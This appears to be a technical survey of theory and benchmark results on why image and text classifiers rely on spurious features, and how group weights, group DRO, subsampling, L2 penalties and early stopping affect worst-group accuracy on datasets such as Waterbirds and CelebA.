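Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in a class, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of those with the spurious feature, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number in the other class with it. The v terms measure the strength of the two features. With group sizes like those of Waterbirds, there are about 1,120 waterbirds, and water backgrounds appear with about 1,060 of them and with 180 landbirds. The background feature would outpace the bird feature if its squared strength were more than about 1.3 times the bird feature's.

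Their next theorem covers a slightly later stage of training. Let R be a feature's noise divided by its strength. If the classes are balanced and exceptions are rare enough, the core feature contributes at most about √2 · R_proxy/R_core to the output on ordinary examples. If the proxy's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, this is about 0.14, while the target output is 1 or −1. In their experiment with colored digits, where most images of a digit share a color, a small image network's output depended almost entirely on color up to the second epoch.

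This is a different route to the proxy rule. If an unweighted network stops training early, the proxy still dominates, which is consistent with the 6.7% worst-group accuracy of the one-epoch ERM run on Waterbirds. But the proof still assumes a cleaner proxy and does not establish which classifier the network reaches at the end of training.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses another simplified model to derive how the growth of each example's margin changes during training. For ordinary examples, the growth always slows down. For an exception, it can speed up if the example's spurious part outweighs its core part, and otherwise it slows down less than for a comparable ordinary example. Training can therefore fit exceptions differently, even within one group, and treating all exceptions as equally hard to memorize leaves out this difference.

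*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) comes closer to the networks in the experiments, with ReLU units, the logistic loss and training on small batches. The proxy is a linear feature, and the core feature is quadratic, so no linear rule can use it. The paper proves that an easier proxy makes the core feature emerge more slowly. Training is online, with fresh examples in each batch, so the network has no fixed set of exceptions to memorize. Its reliance on the proxy must have another cause, which a penalty that works by preventing memorization would not remove. The theory also predicts that discarding majority examples slows the initial learning of the proxy. In the paper's own experiments, the network kept the proxy after learning the core feature, with separate groups of neurons for each.

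## Theory of penalties with and without group weights

When a linear model fits all its training data and is trained indefinitely, fixed group weights do not change the classifier it approaches. In practice, however, group DRO changes its weights during training, real networks are not linear, and most runs use at least a small penalty. Proofs published since 2021 extend the result to some of these cases and suggest how strong a penalty has to be before group weights matter. Other proofs cover a penalty without group weights, the setup that reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 21.3%.

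### Why group weights fade

Because the loss on an example with a large margin m is close to e⁻ᵐ, multiplying it by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as lowering the margin by log w. With inverse-frequency weights on Waterbirds, a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and log 62 is 4.1. When margins are around 5, the weight makes the waterbird's margin count as 0.9, which is a big difference. When margins are around 100, it counts as 95.9, and the weight hardly matters.

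The group weights therefore lose their effect if the margins keep growing. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave conditions under which this happens. The loss must have an exponential tail, and the network's output must change smoothly with its parameters. Multiplying all the parameters by a constant must also multiply the output by a fixed power of that constant, as in ReLU networks without bias terms. Once such a network separates its training data, gradient descent makes the norm of its parameters grow without limit, whatever the group weights.

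For linear models, they also bounded the distance between the current direction of the weights and the max-margin direction θ*. After t steps it is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\Vert\, w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}$$

Here γ* is the largest possible margin, M limits how extreme the weights can be, and p* measures how much each training example counts in determining the max-margin classifier. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between p* and the weights w. The weights affect only the numerator, so they can change the speed of convergence but not the limit. Training approaches the limit fastest when the heavily weighted examples are nearest the boundary.

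At this slow rate, group weights could still have a large effect when the Waterbirds runs end, which may be one reason group DRO beat ERM by 17 points there despite a perfect fit. But the formula is an upper bound for linear models, so it can't show whether this explanation holds for ResNet50.

Xu and colleagues proved a weaker result for nonlinear networks. As the penalty λ shrinks towards zero, the smallest margin of the best penalized network, relative to the size of its weights, approaches the largest possible value, again regardless of the group weights. Two networks with the same smallest margin can still classify new photographs differently, so the result does not guarantee that the group weights have no effect on accuracy.

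If a linear model cannot separate its data, the group weights have a lasting effect. Xu and colleagues divided the data into a part the model can separate and a remainder it cannot. On the remainder, the weighted loss has a single best solution, which is finite and depends on the group weights. A strong penalty and early stopping also preserve the influence of the group weights, because they keep the norm of the model's parameters from growing without limit. Dropout does not limit the norm, as Byrd and Lipton suspected. Xu and colleagues warned that restoring the influence of the group weights need not improve accuracy on new data, because a penalty changes the margins too.

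### Why every weighting reaches the same fit

The argument above depends on a loss that approaches zero only as the model's weights grow. With the squared loss, the model can fit the data perfectly with finite weights, but group weights still make no difference. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* for what they call generalized reweighting, which covers any method that gives each example a weight at each step, even if the example weights change during training. ERM, reweighting and group DRO are special cases.

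For a linear model with the squared loss, one step of such a method is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\,x_i\,\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i - y_i\big)$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example i at step t. Each step changes θ by adding multiples of the training inputs, and the weights affect only the multiples. The model can therefore only move within the span of the inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. If there are n linearly independent inputs and more than n parameters, the span has n dimensions. Fitting n examples imposes n equations, so exactly one reachable model satisfies them all.

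A linear model with two parameters and one training example shows why reweighting may not change the solution that gradient descent finds. Let the input be (2, 1) and the target 5. The parameters (2, 1) fit the example, since 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and so do (1, 3). But gradient descent starting from zero can only reach multiples of (2, 1), and the only multiple that fits is (2, 1). Giving the example a weight of 100 makes the steps bigger, but they still lead to (2, 1). This is also the perfect fit with the smallest norm, so it plays the same role as the max-margin classifier.

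Zhai and colleagues proved that the training loss reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight settles at a positive value. Group DRO plausibly meets this condition, because its group weights hardly move once every group's loss is near zero. Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with a linear model of 784 parameters. ERM, reweighting and group DRO ended at the same parameters, with a norm of about 0.63, and the group weights in group DRO settled.

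#### Very wide networks

The same argument applies to a network that behaves like a linear model during training. For small changes in the parameters, any smooth network is approximately linear in them:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta^{(0)}) + \big(\theta-\theta^{(0)}\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta^{(0)})$$

In this approximation, the gradient at the start of training replaces the input x. A very wide network can fit its data while each parameter moves only slightly, so the approximation can hold throughout training. For fully connected networks with the squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that the predictions of a generalized reweighting method and ERM differ in the long run by at most order $\text{width}^{-1/4}$, for any input of length 1 or less. Making the network 16 times wider halves this bound.

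They found a flaw in an earlier proof that wide networks stay close to this approximation, and fixed the proof by setting the last layer's weights to zero at the start. With those weights at zero, changing an earlier layer does not change the output, so the gradients of all earlier layers are zero. Their linear approximation therefore trains only the last layer, on random features. Apart from the loss, it is closer to the random-feature model that Sagawa and colleagues fitted to Waterbirds than to a ResNet50 whose features change during training.

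Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for such wide networks may not apply to ordinary ones, and their theorems assume training without early stopping. The default runs give the theory mixed support, since group DRO matched ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA but not on Waterbirds.

Zhai (2025) still held much the same view of reweighting in his doctoral thesis, *Contextures*, where he lists among the takeaways that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the data distribution changes.

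### Penalties too weak to matter

Zhai and colleagues then added an L2 penalty that pulls the parameters towards their starting values:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^{(0)}\rVert_2^2$$

For a linear model with the squared loss and fixed weights, the solution is

$$\theta^* = \theta^{(0)} + \big(XQX^\top+\mu I\big)^{-1}XQ\,\big(Y-f^{(0)}(X)\big)$$

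where the columns of X are the inputs, Y contains the targets, $f^{(0)}(X)$ contains the model's initial predictions and Q is a diagonal matrix of the weights. This solution does depend on Q, so the penalty gives the weights a lasting effect. Zhai and colleagues proved that for wide networks the effect is small unless the penalty raises the training loss: if the average training loss settles below ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most an amount of order √ε.

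The linear case shows where √ε comes from. Unpenalized ERM fits every target exactly, so the penalized model's training errors are also its differences from ERM. If the average loss is below ε, the squares of these n differences add up to less than 2nε. Hence for any new input x of length 1 or less,

$$\big|f_{\text{reg}}(x)-f_{\text{ERM}}(x)\big| \le \frac{\sqrt{2n\varepsilon}}{s_{\min}}$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of X, which is small when some of the inputs are nearly redundant.

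The bound averages over all training examples equally, so a few badly fitted examples barely raise ε. If the Waterbirds labels were 1 and −1, and a model predicted −1 for each of the 56 waterbirds on land but fitted everything else exactly, each of those 56 examples would have a squared loss of 2 and the average loss would be only 0.023. But √(2nε) would be about 15, far too large to rule out any change in the predictions. The bound is informative only if the model also fits the exceptions closely. A penalty can therefore worsen training performance, as the theorem requires, by fitting a small group less closely, with little change in average accuracy. Group DRO behaved this way on CelebA under the strong penalty.

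On the six digit images with μ = 0.1, ERM, reweighting and group DRO still converged to the same parameters, and their training losses fell to about zero. With μ = 10, the losses stayed above zero and the three methods reached different parameters.

#### The guarantee for classification is much weaker

With the logistic loss, Zhai and colleagues proved for linear models that any generalized reweighting method whose weights settle at positive values converges in direction to the max-margin classifier. They could not extend this to wide networks without a penalty, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down. With a penalty, they proved that a wide network whose average training loss settles below ε gives the same label as the max-margin linearized network on every input x where the latter's score is large enough:

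$$|f_{\text{MM}}(x)| > \frac{C}{\sqrt{-\log 2\varepsilon}}$$

The constant C does not depend on ε. At ε = 0.01 the threshold is 0.51C, and at ε = 0.000001 it is 0.28C. Cutting the training loss by a factor of 10,000 therefore reduces the threshold by less than half, whereas it would shrink the squared-loss bound by a factor of 100. The theorem does not rule out that group weights affect many predictions at training losses most people would call zero.

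Zhai and colleagues also trained the linear model on the six images with the logistic loss for 10 million epochs. The loss became so small that the computer rounded it to zero, and training halted before the methods had converged. The ERM and reweighted parameters still differed in direction by about 0.06.

### Losses with heavier tails

The fading depends on the exponential tail of the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced it with a tail that falls as 1/mᵅ, where α is a positive constant. Then

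$$\frac{w}{m^\alpha} = \frac{1}{\big(m/w^{1/\alpha}\big)^\alpha}$$

so a weight divides the margin by a constant instead of subtracting one from it. With α = 1, a weight of 62 makes a margin of 100 count as 1.6, and a margin of 1,000 count as 16. Growing the weights of the network does not cancel this effect.

They proved that gradient descent on a linear model with separable data then converges to the direction

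$$\hat\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert=1}\;\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{w_i}{(y_i\,x_i\cdot\theta)^\alpha} \quad\text{with every margin positive}$$

which depends on the weights, unlike the max-margin classifier.

Their theorem about accuracy concerns two classes and no spurious attribute. Each class forms a cluster in a high-dimensional space, the larger class has τ times as many training examples, and the test set is balanced. If τ is large enough, the max-margin classifier gets at least 1/8 of test examples wrong. With α = 1 and a weight of about τ³ on the smaller class, the error of the heavy-tailed classifier falls towards zero as the dataset grows, if the clusters are far enough apart.

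It is surprising that the right weight is τ³, because weighting by inverse frequency would give τ. The reason is that examples in very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, as the noise vectors were in the previous section. The classifier is then a sum of the training examples with coefficients $c_i$, and the margin of each example is proportional to its own coefficient. Minimizing $\sum w_i/c_i$ with $\sum c_i^2$ fixed gives

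$$c_i \propto w_i^{1/3}$$

The max-margin classifier gives all examples roughly equal coefficients, so the larger class, which has τ times as many examples, has τ times as much influence on the boundary. For the two classes to have equal influence, each example in the smaller class needs a coefficient τ times larger, which requires a weight of τ³.

#### Results on CelebA

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 2% of the CelebA training set, which left only 33 images in the smallest group. They trained ResNet50 until it fitted every image, without early stopping or a strong penalty, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The test set had 180 images from each group.

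| Training | Balanced average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, no weights | 79.6% | 43.1% (2.9) |
| Usual loss, group weights | 79.3% | 43.1% (2.9) |
| Usual loss, subsampled groups | 82.3% | 72.1% (8.6) |
| Heavy-tailed loss, tuned group weights | 82.4% | 53.3% (1.5) |
| Usual loss, group DRO | 84.8% | 60.4% (2.4) |
| Heavy-tailed loss, group DRO | 86.7% | 66.5% (1.9) |

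Weights did not change worst-group accuracy with the usual loss but raised it by about 10 points with the heavy-tailed one, a real but modest gain. The first two rows have identical worst-group figures, including standard errors, so one may be a copying error. Subsampling did much better on the worst group, although its results varied a lot between runs. Group DRO also beat ERM by 17 points with the usual loss and a perfect fit, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the equivalence theorems.

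With the same group weights, the usual loss with early stopping reached a balanced average of 84.9%, while the heavy-tailed loss trained to a perfect fit reached 80.7%. Squaring the group weights raised the heavy-tailed loss to 82.7%. Wang and colleagues did not compare their loss with a strong L2 penalty.

Zhai and colleagues found that with the heavy-tailed loss on the six images of digits, the parameter directions of ERM and reweighting differed by more than 0.22 when training stopped, and the difference was still growing.

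#### Asking for larger margins on exceptions

Another remedy changes the size of the margin that each group has to reach. Several losses do this by multiplying the network's scores by a constant that depends on the group or class. The linear model in the previous section gives an idea of why it might help. Suppose that 10% of examples are exceptions and that they must reach a margin of k while the others must reach 1. For a classifier that uses only the proxy, the smallest average cost of memorization is

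$$p(1-p)(1+k)^2$$

with p the share of exceptions. At k = 1 this is 0.36, against 0.46 for a classifier that uses only the core feature, so the proxy has the smaller norm. At k = 2 it is 0.81, against about 0.63 for the core feature. Doubling the required margin on exceptions is enough to reverse the order.

Some other losses add a constant to the scores, but this fades in the same way as the effect of group weights. In Wang and colleagues' CelebA experiment, a loss that used both group weights and added constants had a worst-group accuracy of 51.3%, about the same as the heavy-tailed loss.

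These methods all look for a better classifier among those that fit the training data perfectly, and there may not always be one. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald et al. (2022) proved that in a simple setting, every classifier that fits all the training data with a nonzero margin fails a set of invariance requirements, which formalize robustness and fairness. They also gave an algorithm that does not fit all the data and meets the requirements in the same setting. If that carries over to networks, changing the loss would be no substitute for a strong penalty or early stopping. The proof covers only the simple setting, though they also checked the result on Waterbirds.

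### Ridge regression: a penalty without group weights

Linear regression with an L2 penalty (ridge regression) is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how the penalty alone affects reliance on a proxy. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied examples made of two parts, a core part $x_{\text{core}}$ and a spurious part $x_{\text{spu}}$, each containing d numbers. The label g depends only on the core part and random noise, but the two parts are correlated.

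To measure reliance on the proxy, they pair the spurious part of one example with the core part $\tilde x_{\text{core}}$ of an unrelated one, and compare the model's output f with the first example's label:

$$\mathcal C = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x_{\text{core}},\,x_{\text{spu}}),\; g\big)$$

For instance, they take a picture of a boat on blue water and replace the boat with a truck. If the model's output still leans towards "boat", the water must be the cause. A model whose output does not depend on the spurious part has $\mathcal C = 0$.

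With no penalty and more examples than dimensions, $\mathcal C$ is zero on average over the label noise. Ordinary least squares gives

$$\hat\theta = \theta^* + (Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top\varepsilon$$

where θ* contains the true weights, the rows of Z are the examples and ε is the label noise. The true weights on the spurious part are zero, and the noise is unrelated to the spurious part, so any remaining reliance is accidental. It also becomes small when there are many more examples than dimensions.

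With a penalty λ > 0, the solution no longer splits up this way, and the model starts to rely on the proxy. Bombari and Mondelli derived a formula for $\mathcal C$ when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Reliance is zero at λ = 0, rises as λ increases, and falls back towards zero when λ is so large that all the model's outputs shrink. It is higher when the spurious part correlates more closely with the core part, or when most of the variation in the spurious part lies along a few directions. They use this concentration of variation to measure how simple the proxy is, since a uniform background varies in fewer ways than a boat. When they spread the variation in the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs more evenly across directions, reliance on the background fell.

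They also proved that tuning λ in the usual way, to minimize the loss on new data from the same distribution, gives a model that relies on the proxy. The result assumes enough examples and a core part whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. At the chosen λ, reliance is still increasing with λ. Using the proxy lowers the loss on that distribution, but raises it when the proxy and the core part become independent.

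### A two-feature example

Consider a core feature and a spurious feature that each equal 1 or −1, with a correlation of 0.9. They agree 95% of the time, like bird and background in Waterbirds. Let the label equal the core feature, so that the true weights are (1, 0). With unlimited data, ridge regression gives

$$\hat\theta = (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

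where Σ is the covariance matrix. Working this out gives

$$\text{core weight}=\frac{\lambda+0.19}{(1+\lambda)^2-0.81}, \qquad \text{proxy weight}=\frac{0.9\,\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-0.81}$$

| λ | Core weight | Proxy weight | Proxy's share of the total | Reliance $\mathcal C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 24% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 43% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 47% | 0.07 |

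The penalty moves weight from the core feature to the proxy because splitting a weight between two similar features makes the sum of squares smaller. More precisely, the true weights (1, 0) are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The first direction corresponds to what the two features have in common and has a variance of 1.9. The second corresponds to their difference and has a variance of 0.1. Ridge regression multiplies each part by

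$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

where s is the variance in that direction. At λ = 0.1, the common part keeps 95% of its size and the difference only 50%. The core weight is then half the sum of these factors, 0.725, and the proxy weight half their difference, 0.225. The data contain little information about what separates the two features, because only 5% of the examples do so, and the penalty removes that information first.

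Reliance $\mathcal C$ peaks at λ = 0.44 and then falls, but the proxy's share of the weights keeps rising towards 47%. The share matters more for a classifier, because dividing both weights by ten would divide $\mathcal C$ by ten without changing any predicted label.

The table assumes unlimited data, where λ = 0 gives the lowest loss. It therefore leaves out the reason for adding a penalty, which is noise in small samples. With n examples, label noise of variance σ², and a sample covariance that matches Σ, the loss is lowest at λ = 2σ²/n. For n = 20 and σ² = 1, this gives λ = 0.1, where the proxy weight is already 0.23.

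#### The same example with balanced groups

If training weights the groups equally, the two features agree in half of the weighted examples and disagree in the other half. Their correlation is then 0, Σ is the identity matrix, and the solution is

$$\text{core weight}=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \text{proxy weight}=0$$

The proxy weight is zero at every λ. The penalty still shrinks the core weight, but moving weight to the proxy would not lower the penalized loss.

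Group DRO gives the same result in this example. Reversing the sign of the proxy weight swaps the losses of the ordinary examples and the exceptions, so the worst loss and the penalty stay the same. If a solution has a nonzero proxy weight, averaging it with the version with the sign reversed gives a proxy weight of zero, a worst loss that is no higher and a smaller penalty. The best solution therefore has a proxy weight of zero.

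### Large models behave like penalized ones

The ridge results so far assume more examples than dimensions, whereas networks usually have more parameters than examples. Bombari and Mondelli covered that case with a random-feature model like the one that Sagawa and colleagues fitted to Waterbirds, but with other activation functions in place of ReLU. They proved that if the number of random features p is much larger than n, the model's predictions on new inputs are almost the same as those of plain ridge regression with a different penalty:

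$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

Here $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation function and $\tilde\mu^2$ the nonlinear part. The effective penalty $\tilde\lambda$ is positive even without an explicit penalty (λ = 0), so a large model can still rely on the proxy. With d = 400, n = 2,000 and the tanh activation function, $\tilde\lambda$ was about 0.05 and the measured reliance was positive. With an almost linear activation function, $\tilde\lambda$ was about 0.005 and the reliance was close to zero.

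The nonlinear part acts as a penalty because it gives each training example a direction nearly its own. The model can use those directions to fit what the linear part leaves over, with almost no effect on its outputs elsewhere. This is the same kind of memorization as in the linear model with noise features from the previous section. There, memorizing a shortfall of $m_i$ costs $m_i^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, so the smallest perfect fit minimizes

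$$\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}\sum_{i=1}^n m_i^2$$

where θ now contains only the core and spurious weights. Multiplying by $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n$ turns this into the average squared shortfall plus an L2 penalty with $\lambda=\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n$. Having room to memorize is thus equivalent to a penalty on the features that generalize.

At λ = 0, $\tilde\lambda$ does not depend on p, so making an already very large model larger should not change its reliance on the proxy. This is consistent with the flat error of large ERM models in the earlier experiments on synthetic data. The contribution of an explicit λ shrinks in proportion to 1/p, so a penalty that is strong for one model is weak for a much larger one. Sagawa and colleagues suspected this when they warned that their curves for different penalties might converge at larger sizes.

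The theorem covers only ERM, but the argument of Zhai and colleagues extends its λ = 0 case to group weights. A random-feature model is linear in its trained weights, so with the squared loss and a perfect fit, group weights lead to the same solution as ERM. A large reweighted model without a penalty therefore predicts like an unweighted ridge regression, in which the correlation between the features is still 0.9 rather than 0.

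The effective-penalty theorem requires an activation function with φ(−z) = −φ(z), which rules out ReLU. But Bombari and Mondelli also trained a two-layer ReLU network, on colored digits and on boats and trucks, and found that it relied on the proxy even with almost no penalty.

### Why the strong penalty hurt ERM and helped group DRO

Together, these results suggest why the strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under ERM on Waterbirds and raised it under group DRO. Under ERM, the bird and the background still have a correlation of 0.9, and the penalty shifts weight towards the background. Under group DRO, the groups are close to balanced, so the background has little predictive value and the penalty mostly limits memorization.

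The two-feature example supports only part of this account, because the penalty never makes the classifier wrong there. For an exception with a core feature of 1 and a spurious feature of −1, the score is proportional to 0.19 + 0.1λ. This is positive at every λ because the core feature always has the larger weight.

The result changes if the proxy is more prominent. Suppose the spurious feature takes the values 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, roughly like a background that fills most of the picture. The same calculation then gives an exception a score proportional to 1.71 − 7.1λ, so the classifier mislabels every exception once λ exceeds 0.24. A model trained on balanced groups still labels them all correctly at any λ. Whether a strong penalty does serious harm under ERM therefore depends on the scale of the proxy as well as on the correlation. On Decoy MNIST, the proxy was a small patch, and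 the penalty reduced reliance on it.

The regression theory also assumes that the core feature is exact and that any noise is in the label. In the synthetic data of Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature was noisy, which leads a model to use the proxy even without a penalty. If the core feature in the original example has added noise with a variance of 1, the unpenalized weights are 0.16 on the core feature and 0.76 on the proxy. That model already mislabels nearly all exceptions at λ = 0, so a penalty can add little to the worst-group error. With balanced groups, the proxy weight is again zero and the error is 16% in every group. The noisy version is closer to the random-feature experiments, where ERM had a poor worst-group error at every λ, and the exact version is closer to the ResNet50 runs, where the penalty made ERM much worse.

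The squared loss penalizes overly confident correct predictions, such as a score of 3 for a label of 1, so in the two-feature example the ordinary examples limit how large the proxy weight can get. The logistic loss sets no such limit, so without a penalty it has no finite solution when the data are separable. The regression result that reliance is zero at λ = 0 therefore has no direct counterpart for a classifier that fits all its data. The ERM networks on Waterbirds and CelebA did rely on the proxy at the smallest λ tested.

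## Benchmark comparisons and the choice of penalty

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, reweighting and group DRO, but they tried only three values of λ on each image dataset and did not include subsampling. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) gave seven methods the same, much larger tuning budget. We can use their results to check whether a strong penalty still helps when every method is tuned equally and thoroughly.

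### Seven methods, one tuning budget

Three of the seven methods use group labels during training: group DRO, reweighting by group and subsampling by group. The other four are ERM, reweighting by class, subsampling by class, and Just Train Twice, which trains a network briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data that contains many copies of them.

For each method on each dataset, Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of settings and trained each combination five times. The settings included the learning rate, the batch size and λ, which could be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They trained ResNet50 for 360 epochs on Waterbirds and 60 on CelebA, and BERT for 7 epochs on the two text datasets. They then kept the combination and the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. These are the worst-group accuracies on the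 test set:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | no | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | no | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
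| Group subsampling | yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling came within 1.7 points of group DRO on average, although it discards over 95% of the images in Waterbirds and CelebA. An epoch took about 5 minutes instead of 39. The three methods that use group labels did not differ significantly except on MultiNLI, where group DRO was clearly better.

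Idrissi and colleagues suggest a reason for that exception. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the MultiNLI sentence pairs, so the proxy rule is of limited use and a network has to learn other features. Subsampling removes the proxy but discards most of the data, leaving about 9,100 of 206,175 pairs. Group DRO keeps all the data and can lower the weight of a group once the network fits it.

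ERM did far better here than in the earlier comparison. Group DRO's lead over it shrank from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 points to 7 on CelebA. Both comparisons use the same datasets and network, so most of the original gap probably came from how thoroughly each team tuned ERM.

### The penalties that won

Idrissi and colleagues also list the best settings for each method. The last column below estimates how much of the weights' original size would remain if the penalty acted alone. It uses the same formula and assumed momentum (0.9) as the earlier estimates for Sagawa and colleagues' runs.

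| Dataset | Method | λ | Learning rate | Batch size | Stopping epoch | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 4 | 257 | 73% |
| Waterbirds | Group reweighting | 1 | 0.00001 | 2 | 3 | 49% |
| Waterbirds | Group subsampling | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4 | 175 | 91% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 1 | 0.00001 | 4 | 6 | 49% |
| CelebA | ERM | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 128 | 40 | under 1% |
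| CelebA | Group reweighting | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 32 | 6 | 73% |
| CelebA | Group subsampling | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 8 | 8 | 57% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 64 | 15 | over 99.9% |

On Waterbirds, the strong penalty did help. The best runs of group reweighting and group DRO used λ = 1, the same value Sagawa and colleagues had used, and the five best group DRO settings all had a λ of 0.1 or 1.

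On CelebA, the best group DRO run used the ordinary λ of 0.0001. The five best settings shared a learning rate and batch size, and their worst-group accuracies differed by only 0.8 points, even though their λ values typically differed by a factor of 20. With a small learning rate and early stopping, the penalty made almost no difference.

The result for ERM on CelebA is harder to explain. All five of its best settings used λ = 0.1, the value at which the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of 37.8%. The learning rate in the best run was ten times higher than theirs. Kulynych and colleagues also reached 73.0% on CelebA with tuned weight decay, early stopping and no group weights, so the result is probably not due to chance. A strong penalty under ERM does not always push a network towards the proxy rule. Worst-group accuracy may swing widely from epoch to epoch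 under such a penalty, and the search may have used group labels to pick a good epoch. The winning setting did vary more between runs than group DRO's, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points against 1.1.

On the text datasets, the best-performing λ values ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01, which are weak penalties with AdamW. In the best group DRO run on MultiNLI, weight decay alone would have shrunk BERT's weights by about 1%. This fits the earlier finding that no λ between 0.01 and 10 helped BERT.

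### Long training

Group DRO and both kinds of reweighting reached their best worst-group accuracy early and then often declined. Group subsampling stayed steady over long runs, most clearly on Waterbirds. To measure how much each method depends on regularization, Idrissi and colleagues repeated the model selection among networks with λ = 0.0001 and no early stopping. In a separate test, they allowed every setting but chose by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. Subtracting the losses that they report gives these averages over the four datasets:

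| Method | Full search | Weak penalty, no early stopping | Chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 64.1 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 64.2 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 61.1 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 77.3 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 70.2 | 65.6 |

Without regularization, group DRO lost about 10 points and group subsampling only 1.5, which put subsampling 7 points ahead. The theory for linear models predicts this, because group weights don't change the smallest-norm classifier that fits every example, whereas discarding examples does. But the test removes the penalty and early stopping together, so the loss can't be attributed to λ alone. On CelebA, at least, early stopping seems to have mattered more for group DRO.

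Idrissi and colleagues give another reason why stopping early helps reweighting. Sampling the groups equally repeats the minority examples often, so a short run sees all of them but only some of the majority examples, much like subsampling. They estimate that the best CelebA run saw 44% of the majority examples because it stopped after 3 epochs. But their list of settings shows that this run stopped after about 6 epochs, and by their formula it would have seen about 97% of the largest group. The best Waterbirds run did stop after 3 epochs and would have seen about 64% of the landbirds on land. The comparison with subsampling is therefore reasonable for Waterbirds but not for CelebA.

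They also simulated a case that Sagawa and colleagues had left open, in which the core feature is almost perfect. A linear model using only that feature would make about one error in 100 billion examples. The proxy was less reliable but four times as large, and the model could use 1,200 noise features to memorize examples. ERM still relied on the proxy and memorized the exceptions. Subsampling made the model rely on the core feature, but reweighting did so only if training stopped early enough.

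### Choosing λ without group labels

Almost every score above, including those for ERM, depends on group labels in the validation set. Without them, Group DRO reached 65.6% even with a group label for every training example (last column of the previous table), while ERM reached 73.5% with group labels only in validation. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter more for choosing the model than for training it. Someone with group-labelled training data could set some of it aside for validation, so the comparison is mainly useful for deciding where to use a limited number of labels.

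Average accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing λ because rare groups barely affect it. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA's validation set, so a stronger penalty that improves accuracy on them can easily lower the average by reducing accuracy on everyone else.

Waterbirds is unusual because its validation set is balanced within each class:

| Group | Training images | Validation images |
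|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 |

A network that classified birds by background alone would score only 50% on this validation set, so even someone without group labels would notice. A validation set with the same proportions as the training data would contain about 14 waterbirds on land. Each one would change that group's accuracy by about 7 points, which is far too coarse for choosing between values of λ.

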